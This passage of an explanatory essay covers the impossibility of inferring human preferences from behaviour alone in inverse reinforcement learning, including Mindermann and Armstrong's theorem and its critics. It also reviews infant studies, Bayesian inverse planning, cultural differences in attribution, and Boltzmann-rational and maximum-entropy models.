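This cannot be calculated until someone specifies *P*(*p*), the probability that a person has each planner. That requires a normative assumption about what counts as wanting something or acting rationally, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Mindermann and Armstrong see this as a case of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

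IRL researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that a person's best choices stay the same if every reward doubles or goes up by the same amount. This is harmless because their ranking of the options doesn't change either. The second comes from watching someone in too few environments. A person who picks tea in a café with terrible coffee might choose differently elsewhere, and an observer who assumes that the person chooses well can find out by watching them there. But if the observer doesn't know how well the person chooses, watching them in every environment is not enough to work out what they prefer.

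Even a change in behaviour can have several explanations. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Similarly, an advertisement might make a tea drinker switch to coffee. They may still want tea, and the advertisement has manipulated them. They may have wanted coffee all along, and it has freed them from a habit. Or they may have wanted tea before they saw it and coffee afterwards, and acted rationally throughout. An AI that chose which advertisements to show would need to know which of these was true, and it could not learn that just from what the person drinks.

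### What a wrong guess can cost

Regret measures how much a person loses when an AI acts for them on a wrong guess. If $V^\pi_R$ is the total reward the AI can expect to produce by following the policy π, and $V^*_R$ is the most that any policy could produce, the regret is

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R.$$

Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. This is because an AI that knows nothing about the reward function cannot rule out its exact opposite, −*R*. Whatever is good under *R* is equally bad under −*R*, so the two regrets always have the same sum:

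$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_R - \min_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_R.$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the best and the worst any policy could do under *R*. At least one of the two regrets must be half that difference or more. Choosing the *R* with the largest difference gives the theorem.

Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and a host has to pour a drink for a guest. Pouring coffee for someone who gets 1 from tea and −1 from coffee causes a regret of 2, the worst possible. A host who tosses a coin causes an average regret of 1 for that guest, and also for a guest with the opposite tastes. No way of choosing the drink can guarantee an average regret below 1 for both guests.

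This is a worst case, and a host who pours tea for people who always order tea will rarely upset anyone. NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published the referees' reports on an earlier draft. One referee made a similar objection, that IRL methods cannot guarantee finding the true reward function but still perform well enough. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that these methods do well on many well-specified problems. Another referee pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret theorem in 2017, and advised the authors to emphasise their result about simplicity, which was new.

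### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations, a preference called Occam's razor. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with any number, but the simplest rule gives 5. Mindermann and Armstrong make this preference precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Ideally, "likes tea and chooses well" would have a shorter program than the alternative explanations.

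Three pairs spoil this hope, and each is easy to build from the policy:

- The **greedy planner** $p_g$ always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Pair it with the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
- The **anti-greedy planner** $-p_g$ always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Pair it with $-R_\pi$.
- The **indifferent planner** $p_\pi$ follows the policy whatever the reward function is. Pair it with a reward of zero for everything.

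For the tea drinker, they work out as follows:

| Pair | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | 1 | 0 | Likes tea and chooses well |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | −1 | 0 | Likes coffee better and chooses as badly as possible |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | Wants nothing |

The first row looks sensible only because the example covers a single choice, whereas a policy covers everything a person does. Suppose the tea drinker burns their tongue most mornings because they can't wait for the tea to cool. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for drinking it too hot, which implies that they wanted to drink it that way and, more generally, that nobody ever makes a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong call all three pairs degenerate because they fit the behaviour perfectly but give no useful information about what the person wants.

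To see why these pairs are simple, start with any compatible pair (*p*, *R*) and the shortest program that produces it. Applying *p* to *R* gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into the indifferent planner ("ignore the reward and do this") and add a reward of zero. If those extra lines have length *c*, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity. This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one, so the indifferent pair is at most *c* more complex than the simplest explanation there is. The argument for the other two pairs is the same, with slightly different extra lines.

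Throwing out these three pairs would not be enough. Suppose that the observer has somehow found the sensible explanation (*p*, *R*), that the person likes tea, dislikes burning their tongue and is impatient. Define −*p* as the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so the pair (−*p*, −*R*) predicts exactly the same behaviour. Its program is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple. According to this mirror image, the person likes coffee and burnt tongues and is spectacularly bad at getting either. An AI that believed it would work hard to give them what they least want.

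### How much depends on the measure of simplicity

The result seems to hold even if complexity measures penalise running time as well as program length. Mindermann and Armstrong consider such measures in an appendix to the longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The indifferent planner is unaffected because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slow because it calculates the reward for every available action, running the whole policy each time. But it can be nearly as fast if it is allowed to read the reward function's code, find the policy inside, and run it once.

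Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either. A reward of zero is the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy planner is about the simplest possible planner. Requiring the two to be roughly equally complex, as some people have suggested, would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow equally silly explanations that mix them. One such explanation is that the tea drinker wants nothing from Monday to Wednesday and wants exactly what they do for the rest of the week.

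A more serious weakness is that the length of a program depends on the choice of programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the extra length *c* is small, but they leave how small to intuition. The referee who knew of the earlier regret theorem also complained that the constant in the draft's proof could be large, and asked for an upper limit, which the published paper does not give.

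Small differences in program length can also matter a great deal. The standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the mirror image starts out 1,024 times less likely than the sensible explanation. The sensible explanation has this advantage only because of the language the programs are written in. In a language where reward functions list what people avoid instead of what they seek, the sensible explanation would need the minus signs. The observer's choice between opposite accounts of a person would then depend on how somebody had designed the programming language.

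It is also unclear how far the result applies to real machine learning, where engineers rarely calculate Kolmogorov complexity and instead use cruder penalties on complicated models, known as regularisation. An editor's note to Armstrong's post says that the proof does not clearly carry over to regularisation, but suggests that regularisation would fail too.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

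The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. They don't rule out that the sensible pair is just as simple, in which case Occam's razor would give little reason to prefer either. Mindermann and Armstrong think the sensible pair is much more complex, so the razor would favour the wrong answer. They call this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one would already have nearly solved the problem.

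Their main argument is that a sensible account of a person contains more information than the degenerate ones. It includes how far each of the person's actions falls short of what they want, in every situation. The degenerate accounts contain almost no such information, because they treat the person's choices as always perfect or always as bad as possible.

Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner has to include this bias and specify how strong it is, why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine, and how susceptible this particular person is. Most people would recognise the mistake at once, but hardly anyone could quantify the bias or a person's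 susceptibility to it.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that "human judgement of irrationality is subject to Moravec's paradox", and they compare it to social skills, which seem simple but are very hard to define as an algorithm. Theirs is version (c) of the paradox, the claim about specification. They support it with a plausible example, but they did not test how well people judge irrationality or try to program that judgement. They also mention that psychologists discovered many biases only recently and that people tend to overlook their own. This supports the claim that people can't describe how they judge irrationality, but it also suggests that people are not always good at judging it.

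Telling a bias from a preference can be hard even when we know exactly what an agent offers to pay. In one scenario in *anchoring vs taste a model*, an agent watches a film in which someone spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. The agent offers £1 for a chocolate bar after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another scenario, the film reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and the agent offers £1 without nuts and £3 with them. In both scenarios, the film changes the offer from £1 to £3, but most people would call the first a bias and the second a taste.

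An observer could explain anchoring as a taste. In an example from *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a bidder values their favourite kind of chocolate at €40, but bids €10 more after hearing the number 60 and €10 less after hearing 0. A perfectly rational bidder who enjoys naming prices close to a number they have just heard could make exactly the same bids. *Three anchorings* notes that nobody seriously defends this explanation. Such near-universal agreement is good evidence that people share an assumption about what is worth wanting, but the bids don't contain that assumption.

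The second argument for the conjecture is that judgments of rationality vary with who makes them. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A sensible account of the tea drinker would therefore contain information about its writer's culture and history, which a record of the tea drinker's behaviour would not supply.

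Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. The best-known attempt is the economic theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they prefer. It is often a good approximation, but it implies that someone who fails at something they could have done must have wanted to fail. This history is fairly weak evidence that no simple method exists. Chess was centuries old before anyone wrote a program that played it well, and the program wasn't especially difficult to write.

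### Would the argument also rule out physics?

A critic of the conjecture replied that similar reasoning would show that physicists can't use Occam's razor to find the laws of nature. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Mindermann and Armstrong explain behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics also has degenerate explanations, such as a universe that began as an empty void with a single law stating that everything that has happened would happen. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

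*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a reason to treat theories of preferences differently from theories of physics when they make identical predictions. Suppose tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without refuting general relativity as well, but an engineer could use either theory to launch a satellite and get the same orbit. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI that tried to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it accepted. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of a coffee drinker. One account is that they don't really want coffee and drink it through some weakness. Another is that they would really like heroin and are making a mistake by never trying it.

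This shows why the choice matters more for preferences than for physics, but not that the sensible explanation is more complex. The critic pointed out that the shortest program for producing a person's behaviour might work by computing what they want and then applying their biases. That program would already contain the information about biases, so the sensible explanation would add almost nothing to it, however much information there was. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely, since nobody has found a simple way to extract biases from behaviour. Nobody knows what the shortest program for a human being looks like, so the conjecture remains open. The mirror image (−*p*, −*R*) would be a problem either way, because it is about as simple as the sensible explanation.

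### Are preferences facts about a person?

Another objection is that values are like the files on a computer. Files are real at a useful level of description, and thinking about them is a better way to predict what the computer will do next than thinking about its transistors. Yet a complete description of the transistors would not mention files, and someone could adapt the theorem to "prove" that the computer has none. On this view, "likes tea" is a rough but useful summary of what a person does, and the theorem does not account for this because it never connects values to anything observable.

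The analogy is good, but it includes a normative assumption of its own. Its proposer suggested defining files as whatever appears when you click on the file viewer, and values as whatever people's actions achieve better than most other actions would. The second definition would rule out the tea drinker who really wants coffee, because it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong say an observer needs this kind of assumption.

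Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further and argues that having a preference is not a fact about the world but an interpretation that an observer chooses for some purpose. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. Armstrong's preference stance aims instead to find out what someone wants in order to give it to them. People take this stance towards each other by instinct and mostly agree on the results, so the results feel like facts. He compares this to explaining thunder by saying that Thor is angry, which comes easily to people but would take far more code than the equations of electromagnetism. He imagines a superintelligent AI that had read all of social science and could predict people perfectly, but still concluded that they were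 fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong".

The theorem shows only that behaviour doesn't determine preferences. There could still be facts about preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal. Someone who thinks misery is bad because of how it feels can accept the proof and still say it is a fact that the tea drinker doesn't want a burnt tongue.

### Looking inside the brain

If behaviour is not enough, the next place to look is the brain. A brain contains more information than its policy, because many different mechanisms could produce the same actions. The commenter Veedrac, whom Armstrong quotes, argued that the theorem compares only abstract descriptions, and that a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes might still be simpler than one who pursues bad outcomes and always fails.

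Mindermann and Armstrong discuss a similar case in another appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win, because his confident play has convinced her that he has the tens. The reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show which one she has. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half.

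But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain are not labelled. Suppose a chess program scores each possible move and plays the one with the highest score. If we reverse the sign of every score and make the program play the move with the lowest, it plays the same game. If we then run the reversed program on a machine that also swaps how positive and negative numbers are stored, exactly the same circuits switch on and off as in the original. Even a complete wiring diagram therefore could not show whether the program was trying to win or was trying to lose and always choosing the worst move for that goal.

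Brain data could still be very useful to an observer willing to make a few assumptions. For example, an observer who assumed that a certain pattern of activity meant enjoyment could look for it when the tea drinker took a sip. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. The assumption would still have to come from somewhere other than the data.

### How many assumptions are enough?

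The idea that the tea drinker secretly wants coffee is so far-fetched that a single assumption ought to rule it out. A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich, when they could have used the knife on themselves. They thought this was reason enough to reject the idea that people always do the opposite of what they want, and that more examples like it would rule out most of the other harmful explanations.

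Armstrong agreed that any particular bad explanation is easy to reject, but there are a great many of them, and he expects many to be simpler than the sensible one. He thinks an observer who kept adding assumptions until only the sensible explanation was left would have written that explanation by hand. The reader replied that adding assumptions would at least make the harmful explanations a much smaller share of those remaining. Neither could say how many assumptions would be enough, and the number does not follow from the theorem.

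*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two possible outcomes if programmers label a few examples of preferences and biases for an algorithm. In the optimistic case, the examples allow the algorithm to make sense of everything else people have written about the subject, from novels to psychology papers. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are so mixed up in the brain that a few examples don't separate them. The algorithm could then read every psychology paper ever written and still be unable to tell them apart, because it would learn only that psychologists write such things.

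In the same post, Armstrong distinguishes the pessimistic case from Moravec's paradox. If inferring preferences is just another skill that people find easy and programmers find hard, a clever enough algorithm will eventually learn it, as algorithms learned to recognise objects in photographs. But if there is no clear boundary between preferences and biases, he thinks the question of what people want may be badly posed, and no amount of intelligence would be enough to answer it.

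## How do people read each other's preferences?

The woman saw that her friend minded the third postponement, although according to Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem she could not have inferred this from behaviour alone. She could argue that this proves the theorem wrong, because her friend might well admit to being annoyed if asked, and she could probably predict how her friend would react to a fourth postponement.

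Armstrong took up this objection in 2019 and accepted most of it. In his account, people have an empathy module, *E*, which estimates what someone wants from what they have done. They also have a prediction module, *P*, which uses that estimate to predict what the person will do next. He expects both modules to be nearly the same in everyone, because natural selection gave all humans much the same mental machinery. If *h* is the friend's past behaviour, and *h*\* is the same history with the friend's private thoughts added, then

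$$E_{\text{woman}}(h) \approx E_{\text{bystander}}(h) \approx E_{\text{friend}}(h^*).$$

The woman, a bystander and the friend herself therefore reach about the same answer. But they would also agree if their shared module were wrong, just as thermometers from one faulty batch can all show the same wrong temperature.

Successful predictions do not settle the matter either. If a species' *E* gave the opposite of the human answer and its *P* reversed it back, its members would agree with each other and predict behaviour as well as people do.

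The friend's own word is better evidence than a bystander's, because she knows some of what went through her mind. But relying on it means assuming that people know what they want and say so. Armstrong concludes that the theorem is true of an observer who assumes nothing, but that people do make assumptions. He thinks gut feeling is a good guide to other people in ordinary circumstances. His explanation of why people agree is a hypothesis, which he did not test with experiments. Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people share an assumption linking actions to wants, and some of their evidence comes from babies.

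### What babies make of effort

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether babies expect an agent to prefer the goal it worked harder for. They showed 80 ten-month-olds animations of a character that could approach either of two others. In the first experiment, a wall fell in the character's path each time. The character jumped a low wall to reach one target but turned back when the wall was medium height. It jumped the medium wall to reach the other target but turned back when the wall was tall.

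Liu and colleagues assume that the value of acting is the reward minus the cost:

$$U = R - C.$$

Suppose the three walls take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the character jumps only when the reward is greater than the effort. The first target must then be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the second between 2 and 3. An observer can work this out even though the character reached both targets equally often.

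The babies then saw the character on flat ground, at an equal distance from both targets, and watched it choose one. Babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so a baby who had made the inference should look longer when the character chose the target it had worked less for. On average, they did:

| Obstacle | Number of babies | Looking time when it chose the target it had worked less for | Looking time when it chose the target it had worked harder for |
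|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps in the ground | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

Liu and colleagues used ramps and gaps to rule out simpler explanations. A character that jumps a higher wall also travels further and faster, so the ramps controlled for distance and speed. The gaps ruled out the possibility that babies merely connect height with value. Individual babies varied a lot, and the researchers did not commit to a predicted direction before the first experiment. They did so before the other two, and both results matched their predictions.

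The looking times support the claim that babies can tell which of two targets a character values more. Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the researchers, went further, telling MIT News that babies seem to understand actions in a "sophisticated, quantitative way". Even inferring which target the character values more requires the normative assumption that the character was not choosing badly.

Ten-month-olds assume that people plan their actions to get the most reward for the least effort. They cannot have learned this by jumping over walls or talking about what people want, because they can do neither yet. The assumption is not necessarily inborn, though. Liu and colleagues suggest that babies might learn it by watching other people, or from the effort of lifting their own arms. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children use this assumption to explain people's actions.

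### Running a plan backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this assumption into a calculation. Someone who is planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer sees what the person does and works back to the goal, using a rule of probability called Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal}).$$

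Here *P* stands for probability, not for Armstrong's module. The last term, called the prior, is how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. The term before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each possible goal and scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a new colleague climbs on a stool to get coffee from a high shelf when there is tea on the counter. Climbing has a cost of 2. If *d* is the value of the coffee minus the cost of climbing and the value of the tea, let the chance of climbing be $1/(1+e^{-d})$. This makes the better option more likely but allows for mistakes. An observer who considers three explanations gets these results:

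| Explanation | Value of coffee | Value of tea | Prior | Chance of climbing | Probability after the climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves coffee | 4 | 1 | 20% | 73% | 54% |
| Slightly prefers coffee | 2 | 1 | 40% | 27% | 39% |
| Prefers tea | 1 | 2 | 40% | 5% | 7% |

If the coffee had been on the counter too, choosing it would have raised the probability that the colleague loves coffee only from 20% to 32%. The climb is stronger evidence because it took effort, and the babies also seemed to expect effort to indicate preference.

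In a fourth explanation, the mirror image of the first, the colleague hates coffee, enjoys climbing and tends to choose whatever they like least. This also gives a 73% chance of climbing, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the colleague climb doesn't change how likely it is relative to the first explanation. If the observer thought it a thousand times less likely before the climb, it is still a thousand times less likely afterwards, however many climbs they see. People dismiss it only because they gave it almost no chance to begin with, and that initial judgment is their normative assumption.

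Later evidence can change which explanation an observer favors among those they take seriously. Zhang, Wu and Jokinen (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, describe Janice, who takes tea two days in a row when the coffee is harder to reach. On the third day both are within easy reach, and she takes coffee. It now looks as if she chose tea earlier because she dislikes having to climb for the coffee. Zhang and colleagues compared a model of this reasoning with the judgments of ten people, who watched a robot go to one of two charging stations and rated which it preferred. The model accounted for 78% of the variation in their average ratings, though its judgments were more cautious than theirs.

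### How well the calculation matches people

To test their model, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and asked them to rate how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached more directly through the gap, and the model made the same inference.

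In this first experiment, with 16 people, the best version of the model correlated at 0.97 with their average ratings. But a much simpler rule, that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards, got 0.96. The model's advantage was clearer in other tasks. When people judged what the dot had wanted earlier in its journey, the model got 0.95 and the simple rule 0.91. When they predicted its route from a new starting point, the model got 0.96 and the simple rule 0.54.

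No single version of the model did well on every task. The version that allowed the dot to change goals was best at the first two tasks but scored only 0.54 when predicting new routes. The version that allowed the dot to stop somewhere on the way to its goal was best at predicting routes but scored 0.58 when judging earlier goals. People apparently change what sort of goal they look for, and Baker and colleagues have no model of how they do this.

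The experimenters also told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens moving towards goals, so participants didn't have to infer that the dots had goals. The correlations measure how closely the model's judgments match people's, not whether people's judgments are right, since a dot doesn't want anything. To test accuracy, researchers need to study people whose wishes they can check, as in studies of relatives who predict what a patient would want.

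### Which explanations come to mind

Someone who wanders slightly on the way home could have had a separate reason for every step. Baker and colleagues' model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, so it infers an errand only when the evidence is strong, such as when someone makes the same detour from several starting points. Favoring simple goals helps because the model already contains an account of how people plan, whereas Mindermann and Armstrong's observer also has to infer how they plan.

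In a maze, the experimenters can also list everything the dot might do, but nobody provides such a list in everyday life. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in which two people at a food truck might, for example, leave without eating, fetch a knife to divide a burrito, or take bites from the same one. Biting from the same burrito suggests that they are close, but less strongly if they are very hungry or the nearest knife is far away.

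For each story, a language model wrote down what else the pair might have done, usually two to four alternatives. It rated each action for effort, for how well it satisfied what they wanted, and for personal risk, which includes sharing saliva or secrets. A planning model then used these ratings to work out what the action implied. Leaving out the weights that Chen and colleagues fitted to people's answers, the cost of an action is

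$$\text{cost} = \text{effort} + \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^{\gamma},$$

where *I* runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the most intimate, and γ sets how quickly closeness removes the discomfort. If γ is 1 and biting from the same burrito has a risk of 0.8, the discomfort is 0.72 for two colleagues with an *I* of 0.1, but only 0.08 for a couple with an *I* of 0.9. So when colleagues share a burrito this way, they probably want it badly.

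Across six experiments with 1,554 American adults, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average change in people's opinions after they learned what the pair did. A version without relationships could not explain why the same action meant different things for colleagues and couples. Correlations between averages like these can be very high even if individuals disagree. Chen and colleagues also changed how the model weighs some alternatives after seeing where its original predictions were wrong.

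The experiments support the idea that people compare an action with a few relevant alternatives, but they do not show how people come up with those alternatives. Chen and colleagues used the language model to generate them and did not claim that human memory works the same way.

The friend's "Fine." is informative for a similar reason. The woman knows that her friend would usually have written something like "No problem, see you next week!", which would have taken only a few more seconds. A stranger reading the reply would not know what the friend usually writes.

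### Same act, different explanation

People in different cultures explain actions differently, which would be unexpected if everyone had exactly the same empathy module. In Joan Miller's 1984 study, people in the United States mostly referred to the person's character, while people in southern India more often referred to circumstances. Macmillan's textbook chapter *12.3 Culture* gives an example of each: "That's just the type of person she is" from an American and "The man is unemployed" from an Indian. Later research found that people in the Middle East, South Asia and East Asia also refer to circumstances more often than Americans do.

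Cultural differences in how people explain behavior affect what they think someone wants. Macmillan uses the example of a bus driver on a muddy road. An American might think the driver is reckless, while an Indian might think the driver has a duty to follow a route someone else set. A reckless driver may be happy to take the risk, but a dutiful one may hate it. Trying to help by giving the driver more freedom would therefore have very different results in the two cases.

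According to Choi et al., explaining behaviour by character is common across cultures, and cultures differ mainly because East Asians give more weight to context. This fits a modified version of Armstrong's account, in which people share the same basic mechanism but learn different priors.

*Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior* (Lillard, 1997) describes cultural differences that are harder to describe as a change of weights. The Ilongot, a people of the Philippines, had a concept called *rinawa* that covers much of what English speakers mean by "mind". But they believed that plants have it too, and that a person's *rinawa* travels during dreams and gradually leaves the body with age. The Azande of central Africa explained some behaviour by witchcraft.

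Lillard also lists seven ways to explain why a woman is jiggling her leg. She may be a nervous person, think it will help her lose weight, be about to give a speech, or have a mother-in-law who makes her nervous. The cause may also be a spirit, too much coffee, or the planets. Only the weight-loss explanation explicitly includes a goal. People who favour different explanations would disagree about whether the jiggling reveals a preference at all, let alone which one.

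Lillard thought such variation was a problem for theories that treat everyday psychological concepts as inborn. Lillard suggested that children may consider many kinds of explanation and keep those that their culture reinforces. Babies everywhere might still connect effort with value, since that idea is much simpler than a concept of mind. But the more of this skill people learn from their culture, the less Armstrong can rely on evolution to explain why they agree.

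### Blind spots

Miller's results also point to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, in which people credit too much to character and too little to circumstances. A reader of Armstrong's argument similarly complained that people overrate their skill and settle for crude theories such as "he just wants money". Armstrong accepted this, but replied that people still agree with one another far more often than agents with random assumptions would. Almost anyone who meets a man who is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches will conclude that he is angry. Such easy cases show that the skill exists, but they are little guide to how well it works when the evidence is ambiguous, as when a friend writes only "Fine."

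People are especially bad at noticing their own biases, and if Armstrong is right that they judge themselves with the same module they use on others, asking someone else may not help. For example, a bidder who offers more for chocolate after hearing the number 60 sincerely thinks the chocolate is worth it, and a bystander who heard the same number may think the bid is reasonable. Their agreement makes the bid look like a preference. People can see the number's influence only by comparing bidders who heard different numbers, which they rarely get to do in ordinary life.

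### Unfamiliar minds

Customs can mislead an observer even when the people involved are thinking in familiar ways. Chen and colleagues point out that in some places people kiss a new acquaintance on the cheek or tell them their salary. By the standards of their American participants, these would suggest a close relationship. In Fiji, according to travel advice that Macmillan reprints, a friendly handshake can last a whole conversation. A visitor who didn't know this might wonder what the other person wanted.

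Armstrong expects the empathy module to work less well on minds that differ more from those it normally deals with. He considers seventh-century China a less typical case for the module than the world of *Star Trek*, because the Chinese of that period had very different ideas about society and good behaviour, while most of the programme's aliens are slightly altered modern people. Both are still close to human compared with other minds that could exist.

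People may not notice when their ability to infer mental states misleads them. Baker and colleagues cite research in which adults watching simple moving shapes got the impression that the shapes had mental states, even after experimenters had told them not to interpret the movements that way.

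## What must an algorithm assume about people to infer what they want?

People assume that someone who drinks coffee doesn't secretly hate it, and they don't notice that they are assuming anything. An algorithm makes such an assumption only if it is programmed in, so researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have had to write down a planner, the process that turns what people want into what they do. They first assumed that people always choose what is best for them, and have been trying to weaken that assumption since.

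### People who never slip

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of inferring what someone wants from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. This assumption rules out a person who drinks tea while really wanting coffee, but many reward functions still fit. One of them gives everything a reward of zero, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin.

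An algorithm that assumes people always choose what they like best can draw the wrong conclusion from a single slip. Suppose someone drinks tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the tenth. Under this assumption, each drink must be at least as good as the other, so the algorithm has to conclude that the person doesn't care which they get. Perfectly consistent choices are not very informative either, because someone who drinks tea every morning might like it slightly more than coffee or vastly more.

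### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in the option's value. In a situation *s*, the chance of taking the action *a* is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action, including whatever it leads to later, and the sum covers every available action. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to never making a mistake. With two options whose values differ by *d*, the chance of choosing the better one is

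$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}.$$

If tea is worth 1 more than coffee and β is 1, the person takes tea 73% of the time. An observer who sees this but assumes that β is 2 solves 2*d* = 1 and infers that the difference, *d*, is only 0.5. The choices determine only the product of β and *d*, so a careless person with a strong preference can choose tea exactly as often as a careful person with a weak one.

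Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an observer who assumes the wrong β but is right about everything else will still rank all policies correctly. The mistake matters when an AI has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose Ann and Bob both value their favourite drink 1 unit more than the alternative, but Ann's β is 2 and Bob's is 1. Ann takes her favourite 88% of the time and Bob takes his 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that β is 1 for both will conclude that Ann cares twice as much as Bob, when she is only more careful.

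Under this assumption, slips are useful evidence of how much more a person values one option than another. Someone who always chose tea would reveal only that they liked it best. If they instead choose tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and water 10%, and β is 1, then tea is worth 0.69 more to them than coffee, and coffee 1.10 more than water.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single choices. The difference matters when options branch. Suppose three routes home are equally good, and two of them begin with the same turn. If drivers follow the rule for whole routes, a third take each route. If they follow it turn by turn, half take the route with its own first turn, because it is one of two equally good options at the first junction. An observer who saw drivers split evenly between the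 three routes, but assumed they chose turn by turn with a β of 1, would wrongly infer that this route was worse than the others by 0.69.

Ziebart and colleagues tested both versions on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the whole-route version predicted a path that shared, on average, 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real one. The average was 77.3% for the turn-by-turn version and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These figures measure how well each version predicts driving, and nobody asked the drivers whether the inferred preferences were right.

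### Slips or private reasons?

Economists arrived at the same formula from a different assumption. According to Rawat and Rust's review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists usually assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random only because they know things the researcher doesn't. For example, someone who normally drinks tea might have coffee after a bad night's sleep. If these hidden influences follow a certain probability distribution, the choices follow the exponential formula exactly.

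The two accounts make the same predictions but call for different kinds of help. If the tea drinker takes coffee by mistake 27% of the time, an AI should hand them tea every morning. If they have a good reason each time they choose coffee, that AI would bring them the wrong drink on 27% of mornings. A record of their choices cannot show which account is true, though asking about their sleep might.

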